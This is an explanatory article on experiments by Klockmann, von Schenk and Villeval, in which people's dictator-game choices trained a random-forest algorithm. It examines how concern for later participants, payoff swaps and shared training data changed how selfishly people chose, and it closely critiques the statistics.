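# Experiments by Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval on human choices as AI training data

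## How the experiments turn a person's choices into training data

Many machine-learning systems learn to make decisions from records of past human decisions. Software that recommends products or approves loans may learn from the choices of customers or staff. If those people chose selfishly, the software can repeat their selfishness in every later decision. People who know that a machine is learning from them might therefore choose more carefully, or less carefully if they think their own choices are only a tiny share of the data.

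In the summer of 2020, the economists Victor Klockmann, Alicia von Schenk and Marie Claire Villeval ran two linked online experiments. Participants divided real money between themselves and a stranger. An algorithm learned from these divisions and then divided real money itself. The researchers varied whom the algorithm decided for and how much of its training data came from any one person.

Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval report each experiment in its own paper. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (2022) tests whether people choose less selfishly when the algorithm will also decide for later participants. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (2022) tests whether people choose more selfishly when their choices are only part of the training data. "Pivotality" here means how much one person's choices determine what the algorithm decides.

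When the first working paper (2021) came out, Klockmann and von Schenk worked at Goethe University Frankfurt and at the Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. Villeval worked at GATE, an economics research unit in Lyon. GATE released both papers as working papers in 2021, and SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, released revised versions in January 2022. The *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* published the final intergenerational paper (2022) later that year. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) published the pivotality paper in the *European Economic Review* under a new title, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*. By then Klockmann and von Schenk also had posts at the University of Würzburg.

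### A session from start to finish

Each session began with five tedious tasks. In each task, participants had to find a given sequence of binary digits in a block of zeros and ones, which took them about 90 seconds. Each participant who finished all five earned 1,200 points to use in the next part, at 100 points to the euro. Klockmann and colleagues wanted participants to feel that the money was theirs. Everyone did the same work for the same reward, so nobody had a better claim to the money.

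The software then put participants into anonymous pairs and randomly made one member of each pair the dictator. The name comes from the dictator game, a standard tool of experimental economics in which the dictator chooses how to divide some money and the receiver has no say. Participants saw only the labels "participant A" and "participant B". Pairs and roles stayed fixed from then on.

Before the first choice, the instructions explained that an algorithm would learn from the dictator's decisions and then make a decision for money. Participants had to answer nine control questions correctly before continuing, including one about where the algorithm's training data came from.

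The dictator now made 30 choices, each between two divisions, X and Y. X never pays the dictator less than Y does, so the papers call X the selfish option and Y the altruistic option. The 30 choices fall into four kinds. In the examples below, the first number is the dictator's payoff in points and the second is the receiver's.

| Kind of game | Number of games | Example of X | Example of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
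| Conflict: the dictator earns more with X, the receiver with Y | 18 | (980, 170) | (760, 490) |
| Both earn more with X | 6 | (990, 480) | (750, 180) |
| Only the dictator's payoff changes | 3 | (1060, 330) | (680, 330) |
| Only the receiver's payoff changes | 3 | (870, 140) | (870, 520) |

Most of the information comes from the conflict games. In the example, a dictator who chooses Y gives up 220 points, or 2.20 euros, and the receiver gains 320. Two other games offer the same trade from different starting positions. In one, X pays (710, 440) and Y pays (490, 760), so the choice determines who ends up ahead. In the other, X pays (440, 710) and Y pays (220, 1030), so the dictator is behind either way. Because the cost and benefit of giving are the same in all three games, any difference in behaviour must come from the dictator's position relative to the receiver. The design follows Bruhin,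 Fehr and Schunk (2019), who used games of this type to estimate how much people care about others' payoffs.

After the 30 choices, the software drew one at random and paid both members of the pair accordingly. In period 31, the algorithm chose between two new options by predicting which one the dictator would have picked. The pair also received the full payoff from that choice.

Period 31 therefore counted for as much pay as the 30 earlier choices together. If all 30 had counted for pay, the algorithm's decision would have made up only about a thirtieth of a participant's earnings, which Klockmann and colleagues judged too little to reveal any effect of training. They also worried that dictators would feel richer as their earnings added up, and choose differently. Under the rule they adopted, each choice had a 1 in 30 chance of counting for pay directly and always entered the training data.

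The software picked the algorithm's game in period 31 at random from six. In three of them, both members earn more with X. The other three are conflict games, in which Y gives the dictator 320 points less than X and the receiver only 220 more. That is a worse trade than in 15 of the 18 conflict games the dictator had already played. Even a fairly generous person would choose X in all six games, so a generous dictator and a selfish one could easily have trained algorithms that acted alike in period 31. Dictators could not have known this when choosing, because the instructions said only that the options would be of the same type as before.

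### How the algorithm learns

The algorithm is a random forest, a standard method for sorting cases into classes. Here the classes are "this dictator would choose X" and "this dictator would choose Y". A forest consists of decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no splits learned from examples. A split might depend on whether the receiver would get more than a certain number of points with Y.

The forest uses eight numbers for each game: the four payoffs, plus the sum of the two payoffs and the difference between them for each option. For each dictator, the software grew ten trees, each from a random sample of the training choices. It chose each split using only a random subset of up to three of the eight numbers. This randomness makes the trees differ, so their errors are less likely to coincide. In period 31, each tree produced a prediction and the majority decided. The forest only picks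 up patterns that link payoffs to choices, and nothing in the procedure explicitly represents fairness or generosity.

To test the predictions, Klockmann and colleagues afterwards trained a forest for each dictator on 24 of that dictator's choices, selected at random, and had it predict the other six. Across the 127 dictators in the pivotality analysis, the forests were right 84.0% of the time. That is about ten percentage points better than always guessing X, since those dictators chose X in about 74% of all rounds (the average of the treatment means, weighted by the number of dictators). A treatment is one version of the experiment, and each participant took part in only one. In the intergenerational experiment, the forests' advantage over always guessing X was somewhat larger, at 81.8% against about 67%.

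Even the ten points may slightly overstate the forest's performance. The accuracies that Klockmann and colleagues list for the separate treatments average 82.2%, not 84.0%. In the treatment where two dictators trained the forest jointly, it was right 77.5% of the time, about as often as dictators there chose X (77.3% of rounds). However, the forests in the actual sessions trained on all 30 of a dictator's choices rather than 24, so they may have predicted better than the test suggests. The dictators seem to have been satisfied, rating how accurately the algorithm's decision matched their preferences at 4.2 out of 5 on average.

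The main outcome is what people choose while they train the algorithm, and every treatment used the same method, so the experiments would be valid even if the random forest's predictions were mediocre.

### Measuring selfishness

The simpler of the papers' two measures is the share of rounds in which dictators choose X. For comparison, someone who cared only about their own money would choose X in at least 27 of the 30 games, or 90%. Someone who wanted the largest total for the pair would choose X in 12 to 15 games, or 40% to 50%. Both papers also report the share for the 18 conflict games alone, which they call the "restricted sample".

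The other measure comes from a formula for how much a dictator values a division:

u = (1 − αs − βr) × own payoff + (αs + βr) × other's payoff

Here s equals 1 when the dictator earns less than the receiver, r equals 1 when the dictator earns more, and each is 0 otherwise. Alpha (α) is therefore the weight on the receiver's payoff when the dictator is behind, and beta (β) is the weight when the dictator is ahead. If both weights are zero, the dictator is purely selfish. A negative alpha means envy, so the dictator would give up points to reduce the payoff of a receiver who has more. If both weights equal 0.5, the dictator values the receiver's points as much as their own and wants the largest total.

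The formula yields an exact price at which a person will give. Take a dictator who is ahead in both options, so that s = 0 and r = 1. The formula shrinks to

u = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff

Giving up one point lowers u by 1 − β. Each point that the receiver gains raises it by β. If the receiver gains g points for every point given up, giving is worthwhile only when βg is greater than 1 − β, that is, when

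g > (1 − β)/β

With β = 0.5, the receiver must gain more than one point for each point given up, and with β = 0.25, more than three points. With β = 0, no gain is large enough.

Klockmann and colleagues estimate a beta of 0.395 for dictators in the baseline treatment, where the algorithm learned from one dictator and decided only for that dictator's own pair. At that beta, the threshold is about 1.53 points gained by the receiver for each point the dictator gives up. In the conflict game from the table, the receiver gains 320 points and the dictator gives up 220. That ratio of 1.45 is just below the threshold, so a typical baseline dictator would keep the money. In a neighbouring game, X pays (940, 150) and Y pays (800, 510). The receiver gains 360 points and the dictator gives up 140, a ratio of 2.57, so the same dictator would give.

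The threshold is higher when the person choosing is behind, because the estimated alpha is only 0.082. The same derivation with alpha in place of beta gives a threshold of about 11 points for one, and no conflict game offers more than 9.5.

Real people are less regular than this, so the model adds a random element. A better option is more likely to be chosen, but not certain to be. The researchers then use maximum likelihood to find the alpha and beta that make the observed choices most probable. They estimate one pair of values for each treatment, as if a single representative dictator had made all the choices in it.

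In the original papers, the notes under the tables of estimates swap the two labels, using alpha for being ahead and beta for being behind. The definition in the text is the one to use, and it also fits the behaviour. Baseline dictators chose X in 58% of the games where they were ahead in both options and in 79% of those where they were behind in both, as expected if they gave the receiver more weight when ahead.

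### The participants and the shared baseline

Because of the coronavirus pandemic, the researchers ran the sessions over Zoom instead of in the laboratory, between July and September 2020. They recruited Goethe University Frankfurt students from the laboratory's regular pool. Participants in the intergenerational experiment kept their microphones and cameras off and identified themselves by a random code. Sessions lasted about 45 minutes, and participants earned an average of 13.17 euros in the intergenerational experiment and 14.25 euros in the pivotality experiment. Participants were on average between 24 and 25 years old, and economics was the most common field of study.

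The researchers preregistered both studies in July 2020, publicly recording their hypotheses and planned sample sizes, which makes it harder to fit an explanation to the results afterwards. They aimed for 30 dictators per treatment, which they say should give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points in the share of X.

This looks optimistic in hindsight. Dictators differed a lot from one another, and the baseline share has a standard error of 2.9 points. A difference between two groups of this size would therefore have to be around 11 or 12 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Where the experiments find no significant effect, they could have missed a moderate one.

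Both papers use the same 34 dictators as their baseline treatment. The intergenerational paper calls the group "Baseline" and the pivotality paper calls it "Full Pivotality". These dictators chose X in 70.29% of all rounds and in 66.01% of the conflict games. Sharing the group saved money and makes the two sets of results easy to compare. But if these 34 people happened to be more generous than Frankfurt students usually are, the dictators in every treatment compared with them would look too selfish in both papers.

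They knew that they were training an algorithm, as did every other participant. Neither experiment had a group that made the same choices without training an algorithm, so the 70.29% includes any effect of that knowledge.

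## Training an algorithm that will also decide for later participants

In the baseline treatment, the algorithm decided only for the dictator's own pair. Outside the laboratory, people whose choices become training data usually never meet the people the software decides for. The intergenerational experiment therefore added a later pair, and the first dictator's choices helped train the algorithm that would divide that pair's money.

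Klockmann and colleagues based the experiment on Aristotle's account of responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry, Aristotle thinks people deserve praise or blame only for what they do voluntarily. To be voluntary, an action must originate in the person and not in some outside force (the control condition), and the person must be aware of what they are doing or bringing about (the epistemic condition). People who produce training data usually choose freely, but they may not know what a machine will later do with their choices. If ignorance is the only obstacle, telling them should be enough to make them choose more responsibly.

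### The five treatments

In the Externality treatment, participants read in the instructions that another pair would take part in the same experiment within days. In that pair's period 31, the algorithm would learn from 60 equally weighted choices, 30 by the current dictator and 30 by the later pair's dictator. The first pair's pay stayed the same as in the baseline. Dictators therefore knew that their choices would affect strangers, but had no financial incentive to take those strangers into account.

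The Offspring treatment added such a reason by also giving the first dictator half of what the algorithm gave the later dictator, and the first receiver half of what it gave the later receiver. If the algorithm gave the later pair 760 and 490 points, the first dictator received an extra 380 and the first receiver an extra 245. The researchers paid this money once the later pair had taken part. A dictator who trained the algorithm to be selfish could now profit from the later pair's payout as well as their own.

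The Offspring Switch treatment added a 50% chance that the first dictator and first receiver would swap these extra payments. In the example, a swap would give the dictator 245 points instead of 380. The swap did not affect what the pair earned on the day.

In the Switch treatment, which had no later pair, the payoff swap applied to the algorithm's decision in the dictator's own period 31. This was done so that the researchers could measure the effect of the swap alone.

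| Treatment | Dictators | Algorithm also decides for a later pair | Extra pay from the later pair's result | Payoff swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34 | No | No | No |
| Externality | 34 | Yes | No | No |
| Offspring | 30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Switch | 32 | No | No | Yes, in period 31 |
| Offspring Switch | 31 | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the extra pay |

The researchers expected the Externality treatment to reduce selfishness, if it changed anything. They expected dictators to be more selfish in Offspring than in Externality because of the second profit. They also expected the payoff swap to reduce selfishness, most of all in Offspring Switch.

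### What the dictators chose

| Treatment | X, all rounds | X, conflict games | Alpha (behind) | Beta (ahead) | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.29% | 66.01% | 0.082 | 0.395 | 11.4 |
| Externality | 71.08% | 68.30% | 0.070 | 0.341 | 11.9 |
| Offspring | 73.00% | 73.00% | −0.041 | 0.343 | 9.9 |
| Switch | 63.85% | 58.16% | 0.123 | 0.492 | 12.3 |
| Offspring Switch | 58.71% | 48.39% | 0.246 | 0.506 | 13.9 |

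Awareness alone did not make the dictators less selfish. They chose X slightly more often in the Externality treatment than in the baseline, but the difference is well within chance (p = 0.85, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment had no effect). The published standard errors are still compatible with an effect anywhere from about 7 percentage points fewer selfish choices to about 9 points more.

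Knowing about the later pair might not change dictators' choices much, because an algorithm trained on selfish choices hurts the later receiver but helps the later dictator. A dictator who identified with the later dictator could feel responsible and still see no reason to choose differently.

The prospect of a second profit did not make dictators measurably more selfish either. The share of X was 1.9 percentage points higher in Offspring than in Externality (p = 0.59). Offspring dictators decided faster, taking about 6.9 seconds per choice against 8.9 in Externality, excluding the compulsory three-second wait that is included in the table. Perhaps the choice felt easier when X meant more money both today and later. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis and call it exploratory.

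Choices changed more with the payoff swap. In Switch, dictators chose X in 63.85% of rounds, 6.4 percentage points less than in the baseline. This difference is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.087), and the evidence is weaker in the conflict games (p = 0.18).

The clearest result comes from comparing Offspring with Offspring Switch, which differ only in the payoff swap. With the swap, the share of X was 14.3 percentage points lower across all rounds and 24.6 points lower in the conflict games (p < 0.001 for both). This comparison excludes the baseline group, so it would hold even if those 34 people were unusually generous. Dictators also took 41% longer to make each decision. They may have been weighing the receiver's interests more carefully, or working out a more complicated payment rule.

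Based on the estimated betas, a typical dictator in Offspring who was ahead would give only if the receiver gained more than about 1.9 points for each point given up. In Offspring Switch, the threshold was about 1.0. In the earlier example of (980, 170) against (760, 490), the receiver gains 1.45 points for each point given up, so the typical dictator would give in Offspring Switch but not in Offspring.

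The change was larger when the dictator was behind, with alpha rising by 0.287 and beta by 0.163. The negative alpha in Offspring would mean slight envy, but it is too close to zero to be sure. At the alpha of 0.246 in Offspring Switch, a dictator who already had less than the receiver would still give up points if the receiver gained more than about 3 for each one.

Klockmann and colleagues describe the new choices as egalitarian, but their detailed results fit a concern for the pair's total payoff at least as well. In the 15 games where Y gives the pair more in total, the share of X was 56.4% in Offspring and 26.9% in Offspring Switch. In the 12 games where X gives the pair more, dictators chose X more than 90% of the time in both treatments. Dictators in Offspring Switch also gave more often when giving widened the gap between the two payoffs. In those ten games, the share of X was 82.3%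 in Offspring and 68.1% in Offspring Switch.

### Whether self-interest explains the change

A payoff swap gives even a purely selfish dictator a reason to care about the receiver's payoff, because the dictator may receive it. This incentive may or may not be strong enough to explain the results.

Take a dictator in Switch who cares only about money. Suppose that this dictator treats each choice as if it would determine both the direct payment and the algorithm's decision. The direct payment is certain to follow the dictator's role, while the payment from period 31 is equally likely to be either share. The expected payoff is

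own + ½(own + other) = 1.5 × own + 0.5 × other

Dividing by the total of 2 gives a weight of 0.75 on the dictator's own payoff and 0.25 on the receiver's. In Offspring Switch, the direct payment and period 31 are both safe, and only the extra payment can be swapped. That payment is half the size, so the expected payoff is

2 × own + ¼(own + other) = 2.25 × own + 0.25 × other

In Offspring Switch, the weight on the receiver's payoff is 0.25 out of 2.5, or 0.10. A purely selfish dictator would therefore give when the receiver gained more than 9 points for each point given up, compared with more than 3 in Switch. Such a dictator would choose X in 80% of all rounds in Offspring Switch and 70% in Switch. In the 18 conflict games, the dictator would choose X 15 times (83%) in Offspring Switch and 12 times (67%) in Switch.

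Dictators in Offspring Switch made far fewer selfish choices than self-interest predicts, with 58.71% overall and 48.39% in the conflict games. Self-interest also predicts more selfish choices in Offspring Switch than in Switch, but dictators made fewer.

Even the weight of 0.10 is probably too high. It assumes that the dictator fully controlled the later pair's algorithm, but half of that algorithm's training data came from someone else. Allowing for this lowers the weight to about 0.06. At that weight, the receiver's gain is too small in every conflict game to make giving worthwhile, so a purely selfish dictator would choose Y only in the three games where it costs nothing.

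The benchmarks, however, describe people who start out with no concern for others, and most dictators had some. The 63.85% in Switch is close to the selfish benchmark of 70%, but baseline dictators also chose X in 70% of rounds without any swap. A better test would be to start with people as they were in Offspring and work out how far the swap should have moved them.

The following calculation is this text's own and uses the published estimates. Suppose that a dictator in Offspring Switch has the alpha and beta estimated for Offspring, and applies them to each payment separately. When the dictator is behind, 90% of the expected pay follows the original roles, and there the receiver's payoff gets a weight of alpha. In the other 10%, the payoffs are exchanged. The dictator now receives the larger amount, is ahead, and gives it a weight of 1 − β. The predicted weight is

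0.9α + 0.1(1 − β) = 0.9 × (−0.041) + 0.1 × 0.657 ≈ 0.03

When the dictator is ahead, the same reasoning gives

0.9β + 0.1(1 − α) = 0.9 × 0.343 + 0.1 × 1.041 ≈ 0.41

The observed weights were 0.246 for alpha and 0.506 for beta. Both are higher than predicted, but the evidence is much stronger for alpha. Alpha exceeds its prediction by about 0.22, roughly three times the standard error if the estimates are treated as independent. Beta exceeds its prediction by about 0.09, or 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Self-interest might therefore explain most of the change among dictators who were ahead, but it does not explain why those who were behind became so much more generous.

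Klockmann and colleagues mention another possibility, based on prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people judge risks. Pessimistic dictators might have overestimated the chance that the swap would happen to them. This would explain only part of the results, because even a dictator who was certain of the swap would have had just 20% of their pay at stake. With 20%, the same calculation gives a beta of 0.48, close to the observed value, but an alpha of only 0.10.

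Participants are very unlikely to have thought that the swap applied to all their earnings, because they answered a control question about which payment it affected.

### The veil of ignorance

Klockmann and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. In Rawls's thought experiment, which *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applies to AI, people choose the principles of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance". Because they do not know what position they will have in that society, they cannot favour themselves and have to judge the principles on general grounds. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that the payoff swap put dictators in a similar position, because they might receive either share and so had to consider the division from both sides.

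The payoff swap resembles a veil of ignorance in one respect, because the decision certainly takes effect and people are unsure only whose payoff they will get. In *Standard vs random dictator games*, Mesa-Vázquez, Rodriguez-Lara and Urbano (2021) distinguish the veil from "role uncertainty", where people do not know whether their choice will be carried out. Role uncertainty can itself have a large effect, with no algorithm involved. In *The role of role uncertainty in modified dictator games*, Iriberri and Rey-Biel found that altruistic choices were the most common under role uncertainty, at 64%, while selfish choices were the most common without it, at 69%.

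But dictators in Offspring Switch faced very little uncertainty about their position. They knew their role from the start, and about 90% of their expected pay depended on their own side of the division. If uncertainty about one's position were the main cause, the response should have been larger in Switch, where more of the pay was uncertain, but it was smaller. Klockmann and colleagues answer that people may adopt an impartial view only when their choices also affect an independent pair, since Rawls meant the veil of ignorance to guide decisions about a whole society.

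This interpretation fits the data, but the researchers added it late. In the May 2021 version, Klockmann and colleagues wrote that the swap was meant to make the harm to the receiver more salient. They added the reference to Rawls and the benchmarks of 70% and 80% in the December 2021 revision, more than a year after the first pairs had taken part. The timing matters little for the benchmarks, which are simple arithmetic, but the researchers chose the interpretation after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

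Risk aversion, rather than a concern for fairness, may lead people to choose equal divisions behind a veil of ignorance. A person who could receive either share can insure against bad luck by making the shares similar. Frignani and Ponti (2012), in *Risk versus Social Preferences under the Veil of Ignorance*, had people choose among divisions when they were equally likely to end up in either position, and concluded that risk aversion alone could explain the choices. Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, found more equal choices behind a veil, but attributed them partly to insurance and partly to an impartial preference for equality.

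Dictators in Switch seem to have chosen as if insuring themselves against a swap. Compared with the baseline, the share of X fell from 57.7% to 48.1% in games where Y narrows the gap between the payoffs, but only from 79.7% to 76.9% where Y widens it. Insurance seems to explain Offspring Switch less well, because dictators there also gave much more often when giving widened the gap, which a cautious person facing a swap would avoid.

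The researchers did not measure the participants' attitudes to risk, so they cannot directly separate caution from fairness. Heufer, Shachat and Xu propose a way to separate them in *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance*. Each person makes an investment choice that affects only themselves, and then chooses how to divide wealth behind a veil of ignorance. Both choices offer the person the same chances of gaining or losing money, so any difference between the two choices must come from how the person feels about other people's wealth.

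### Whether the later pair matters

The claim that people took responsibility for later participants depends on the comparison between Offspring Switch and Switch. Both have a payoff swap, but only Offspring Switch has a later pair. Dictators in Offspring Switch chose X 5.1 percentage points less often than those in Switch across all rounds (p = 0.081) and 9.8 percentage points less often in the conflict games (p = 0.039). Alpha was also higher in Offspring Switch (p = 0.030), while beta was almost the same.

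These results are fragile because the researchers made five comparisons on each measure, which raises the chance that one looks significant by accident. After they corrected for this, the difference between Offspring and Offspring Switch remained significant at the 5% level on all four measures (alpha, beta and both shares of X).

The difference between Offspring Switch and Switch in the conflict games remained significant under only the most lenient of the three corrections, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and only at the 10% level. This procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. The p-value of 0.039 for the conflict games was the second smallest of five, so the procedure multiplies it by 5/2, which gives 0.098. The difference in alpha also remained significant only under this procedure and only at the 10% level. The difference in the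 overall share of X was not significant under any of the three corrections.

According to the working paper's abstract, the later pair of participants and the risk of harm together lead to a "significantly higher" share of egalitarian decisions. Klockmann and colleagues dropped "significantly" from the journal version's abstract.

The treatment averages also allow a rough test of the combined effect, which the working papers do not report. In the conflict games, the payoff swap lowered the share of X by 7.9 points when there was no later pair and by 24.6 points when there was one, a difference of 16.8 points (standard error about 7). Across all rounds, the corresponding difference is 7.9 points (standard error about 4.6). These estimates suggest that the later pair strengthens the effect of the swap, but they are imprecise. Over two-fifths of the 16.8 points arise because Offspring dictators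 were more selfish than baseline dictators, which may be due to chance.

More data would not fully settle the matter, because Switch and Offspring Switch differ in more than the presence of a later pair. The swap affected a full payment on the same day in Switch, but a half-sized payment some days later in Offspring Switch. The smaller stake should have made dictators more selfish, so it cannot explain why they were less selfish. The delay might explain it, if people are more relaxed about money they do not expect to receive yet. Ruling this out would have required a treatment with a delayed, half-sized payment that could be swapped, but with no later pair.

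## Training an algorithm as one contributor among several

In all five treatments of the intergenerational experiment, each dictator alone trained the algorithm for their own pair. In the pivotality experiment, other people could also supply training data, as they usually do for real systems.

Klockmann and colleagues suspected that people might choose more selfishly when they train an algorithm jointly, because they could tell themselves that someone else would do the same anyway. This would resemble the bystander effect, described by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané in 1968, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency if others could help instead. The researchers also drew on a theoretical paper by the economists Roland Bénabou, Armin Falk and Jean Tirole, in which people who want to act selfishly but still think well of themselves tell themselves that their own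 action makes no difference.

Falk and Szech (2017), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested such excuses with live mice. Participants could accept money and have a mouse killed, or refuse the money and save the mouse. Some participants decided alone, while others chose simultaneously in groups of eight, according to an early version of the study, *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes* (2013). If at least one member of a group chose to kill, all eight mice died. A larger share of participants chose to kill in groups than alone, and they were more likely to do so the less pivotal they believed they were.

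The excuse was fairly good in those groups, because a member could save the mice only if the other seven all chose to save them. If each of the seven did so with a probability of 80%, the chance that all of them would is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. At 50%, it would be less than 1%. Pooled training data work differently, because one selfish contributor is not enough to make the algorithm selfish.

### Who trains whose algorithm

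The experiment had four treatments. In Full Pivotality, the shared baseline, the algorithm learned only from the dictator in the pair it decided for.

In No Pivotality, the algorithm learned from 3,000 choices, 30 by the pair's own dictator and 30 by each of 99 dictators from earlier sessions. The experimenters told participants in the instructions that each of the 100 people had a weight of 1%.

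In Shared Pivotality, the algorithm learned from 60 choices, half of them made by one earlier dictator. That dictator's pair also received half of what the algorithm gave the current pair. This is the arrangement from the Offspring treatment, seen from the later pair's side.

In the Full Pivotality-Others treatment, each dictator's choices alone trained an algorithm that decided for another pair in the same session. Someone else's choices trained the algorithm that decided for the dictator's own pair.

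| Treatment | Dictators | Dictator's share of the data for their own pair's algorithm | Effect of the dictator's data on another pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | 34 | 100% | None |
| Shared Pivotality | 34 | 50% | Half of the data behind an earlier pair's extra payment |
| No Pivotality | 29 | 1% | None |
| Full Pivotality-Others | 30 | 0% | All of the data for another pair's algorithm |

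The treatments changed only the part of the pay that came from the algorithm. The dictator alone was still responsible for the direct payment from one of the 30 choices.

Klockmann and colleagues expected dictators in all three other treatments to be more selfish than in Full Pivotality.

### More selfish choices when others contribute

| Treatment | X, all rounds | X, conflict games | Alpha (behind) | Beta (ahead) | Gain per point given up at which a dictator who is ahead will give |
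|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | 70.29% | 66.01% | 0.082 | 0.394 | 1.5 |
| Shared Pivotality | 77.25% | 80.07% | −0.047 | 0.246 | 3.1 |
| No Pivotality | 79.20% | 80.27% | −0.050 | 0.253 | 3.0 |
| Full Pivotality-Others | 70.89% | 68.52% | 0.054 | 0.382 | 1.6 |

Dictators in No Pivotality chose X 8.9 percentage points more often than those in Full Pivotality, the baseline, across all rounds (p = 0.025) and 14.3 points more often in the conflict games (p = 0.019). Dictators in Shared Pivotality chose X 7.0 points more often than the baseline across all rounds (p = 0.045) and 14.1 points more often in the conflict games (p = 0.010). In both treatments, the average dictator made about two and a half more selfish choices in the 18 conflict games than in the baseline.

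The estimated weights on the receiver's payoff also fell. The p-values are 0.040 for alpha and 0.050 for beta in No Pivotality, and 0.056 and 0.020 in Shared Pivotality.

The last column of the table applies the giving threshold to each beta. In the earlier example, where the receiver gains 2.57 points for each point the dictator gives up, the typical dictator would give in Full Pivotality but not in No Pivotality or Shared Pivotality.

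Generosity fell mainly in games where the generous option, Y, gives the pair more in total. In those games, dictators chose X 48.6% of the time in Full Pivotality, 62.2% in Shared Pivotality and 63.9% in No Pivotality. Where X gives the pair more, they chose it over 93% of the time in every treatment.

Sharing the training with one other person (Shared Pivotality) increased selfishness about as much as sharing it with 99 (No Pivotality). If selfishness rose in proportion to lost influence, the effect in Shared Pivotality should have been about half as large as in No Pivotality. It was 78% as large across all rounds and 99% as large in the conflict games. Perhaps one other contributor is enough for an excuse, because nobody is then solely to blame. But the groups are small, and the results are also compatible with an effect in Shared Pivotality half as large as in No Pivotality.

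One reason for caution about the p-values is that Klockmann and colleagues did not correct them for three comparisons with the same baseline. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three and the next by two. After this correction, both effects are still significant at the 5% level in the conflict games (p = 0.030 and 0.038), but neither is across all rounds (p = 0.075 and 0.090).

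The groups also differed in their share of economics students, who tended to choose X more often. The share was 34% in Full Pivotality, 48% in No Pivotality and 50% in Shared Pivotality. When Klockmann and colleagues controlled for gender, age, economics and semester, the effect across all rounds fell from 8.9 to 6.5 points in No Pivotality and from 7.0 to 5.9 in Shared Pivotality. With these controls, both effects are significant only at the 10% level.

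A further problem with Shared Pivotality is that the researchers analysed only 34 of its 61 dictators, those who took part in the same period as the other treatments. They had preregistered 60. The total of 61 matches the number of first dictators in Offspring and Offspring Switch combined, which suggests that each pair in those two treatments had its own successor pair.

Comparing people from the same period is reasonable, but the December 2021 paper should also have reported the results for all 61 people, which appear in neither its main text nor its appendix. If the 27 people left out chose X as often as the baseline dictators, the difference across all rounds would shrink from 7.0 to 3.9 points and would no longer be significant.

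### Responsibility or money

When other people contribute training data, a dictator loses both influence over the algorithm and the future earnings from training it to be selfish. Klockmann and colleagues considered that dictators might make up for those lost earnings by taking more in the 30 choices themselves, in which case the extra selfishness would be about money rather than responsibility.

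Klockmann and colleagues designed Full Pivotality-Others to separate the two explanations. Dictators in this treatment earned nothing from the algorithm they trained but controlled it completely. If lost earnings made people selfish, these dictators should have behaved like those in No Pivotality. They chose X about as often as the baseline dictators, with a difference of 0.6 points across all rounds (p = 0.88) and 2.5 points in the conflict games (p = 0.69). The researchers concluded that lower responsibility, not the change in incentives, causes the effect.

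This null result is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval of about 8 points on either side of the 0.6 estimate. The data are therefore compatible with lost earnings having an effect as large as 8 points, which is nearly all of the 8.9-point effect to be explained. In the conflict games, the interval is about 12 points on either side.

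A better test compares No Pivotality directly with Full Pivotality-Others. Klockmann and colleagues report no p-value for this comparison. Dictators' own financial incentives are nearly equal in the two treatments, because their data make up 1% and 0%, respectively, of the training data for their own pair's algorithm. However, their influence over an algorithm differs greatly. Calculations from the published means and standard errors show that dictators chose X 8.3 percentage points more often in No Pivotality (z = 2.25, p ≈ 0.02). In the conflict games, the difference was 11.8 percentage points (z = 2.12, p ≈ 0.03).

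This comparison does not depend on the 34 baseline dictators, who may have been unusually generous. It is also more robust to adding the controls, with a gap of 7.8 points. The evidence from the estimated weights is weaker, at p ≈ 0.06 for beta and p ≈ 0.11 for alpha.

The explanation based on money was never very strong in theory. Let u be the value of a division to the dictator, according to the formula that weighs both payoffs. If each choice affects the direct payment and the algorithm's decision equally, it is worth

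u + u = 2u

in Full Pivotality. In No Pivotality, it is worth about

u + 0.01u = 1.01u

In both cases, the option with the higher u also has the higher total. The dictator loses future earnings, but the receiver's future payoff depends less on the choice by the same proportion. Klockmann and colleagues use the same reasoning to justify leaving period 31 out of their estimates. Lost earnings could therefore matter only if people also had some other motive, such as wanting to reach a certain income.

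The share of X in the conflict games rose from 66% to 80%. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that lower stakes made dictators careless, because careless choices should move the share towards 50%.

### Whether it matters that outsiders are affected

Full Pivotality-Others also differs from No Pivotality in that the dictator's data affect people outside the pair, by deciding the pay of two strangers. Dictators might have been more generous out of concern for those strangers. Klockmann and colleagues dismiss this possibility because the Externality treatment had no significant effect in their other experiment, but that result was also imprecise.

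The four treatments together provide a better answer. They can be arranged by whether the dictator trains the algorithm alone and whether the data affect another pair:

| Share of X, all rounds | Only the dictator's own pair affected | Another pair affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator is the only trainer | 70.29% (Full Pivotality) | 70.89% (Full Pivotality-Others) |
| Dictator is one of several trainers | 79.20% (No Pivotality) | 77.25% (Shared Pivotality) |

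On average, the share of X was 7.6 points higher when others also trained the algorithm (standard error 2.5). In the conflict games it was 12.9 points higher (standard error 3.8). Affecting another pair changed the share by only −0.7 points across all rounds (standard error 2.5). The comparison is imperfect because being one of several contributors meant providing half of the training data in one treatment and 1% in the other, but it is still the strongest evidence in the experiment that influence over the algorithm matters.

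Klockmann and colleagues gave externalities more attention in later versions. In the abstract of the revised working paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Pivotality*, they added that the effect is "independent from the existence of externalities", and they repeated this claim in the abstract of the published 2025 article. In the article, they also cited more research on excuses, such as Christine Exley's work on how people use risk to excuse giving less to charity.

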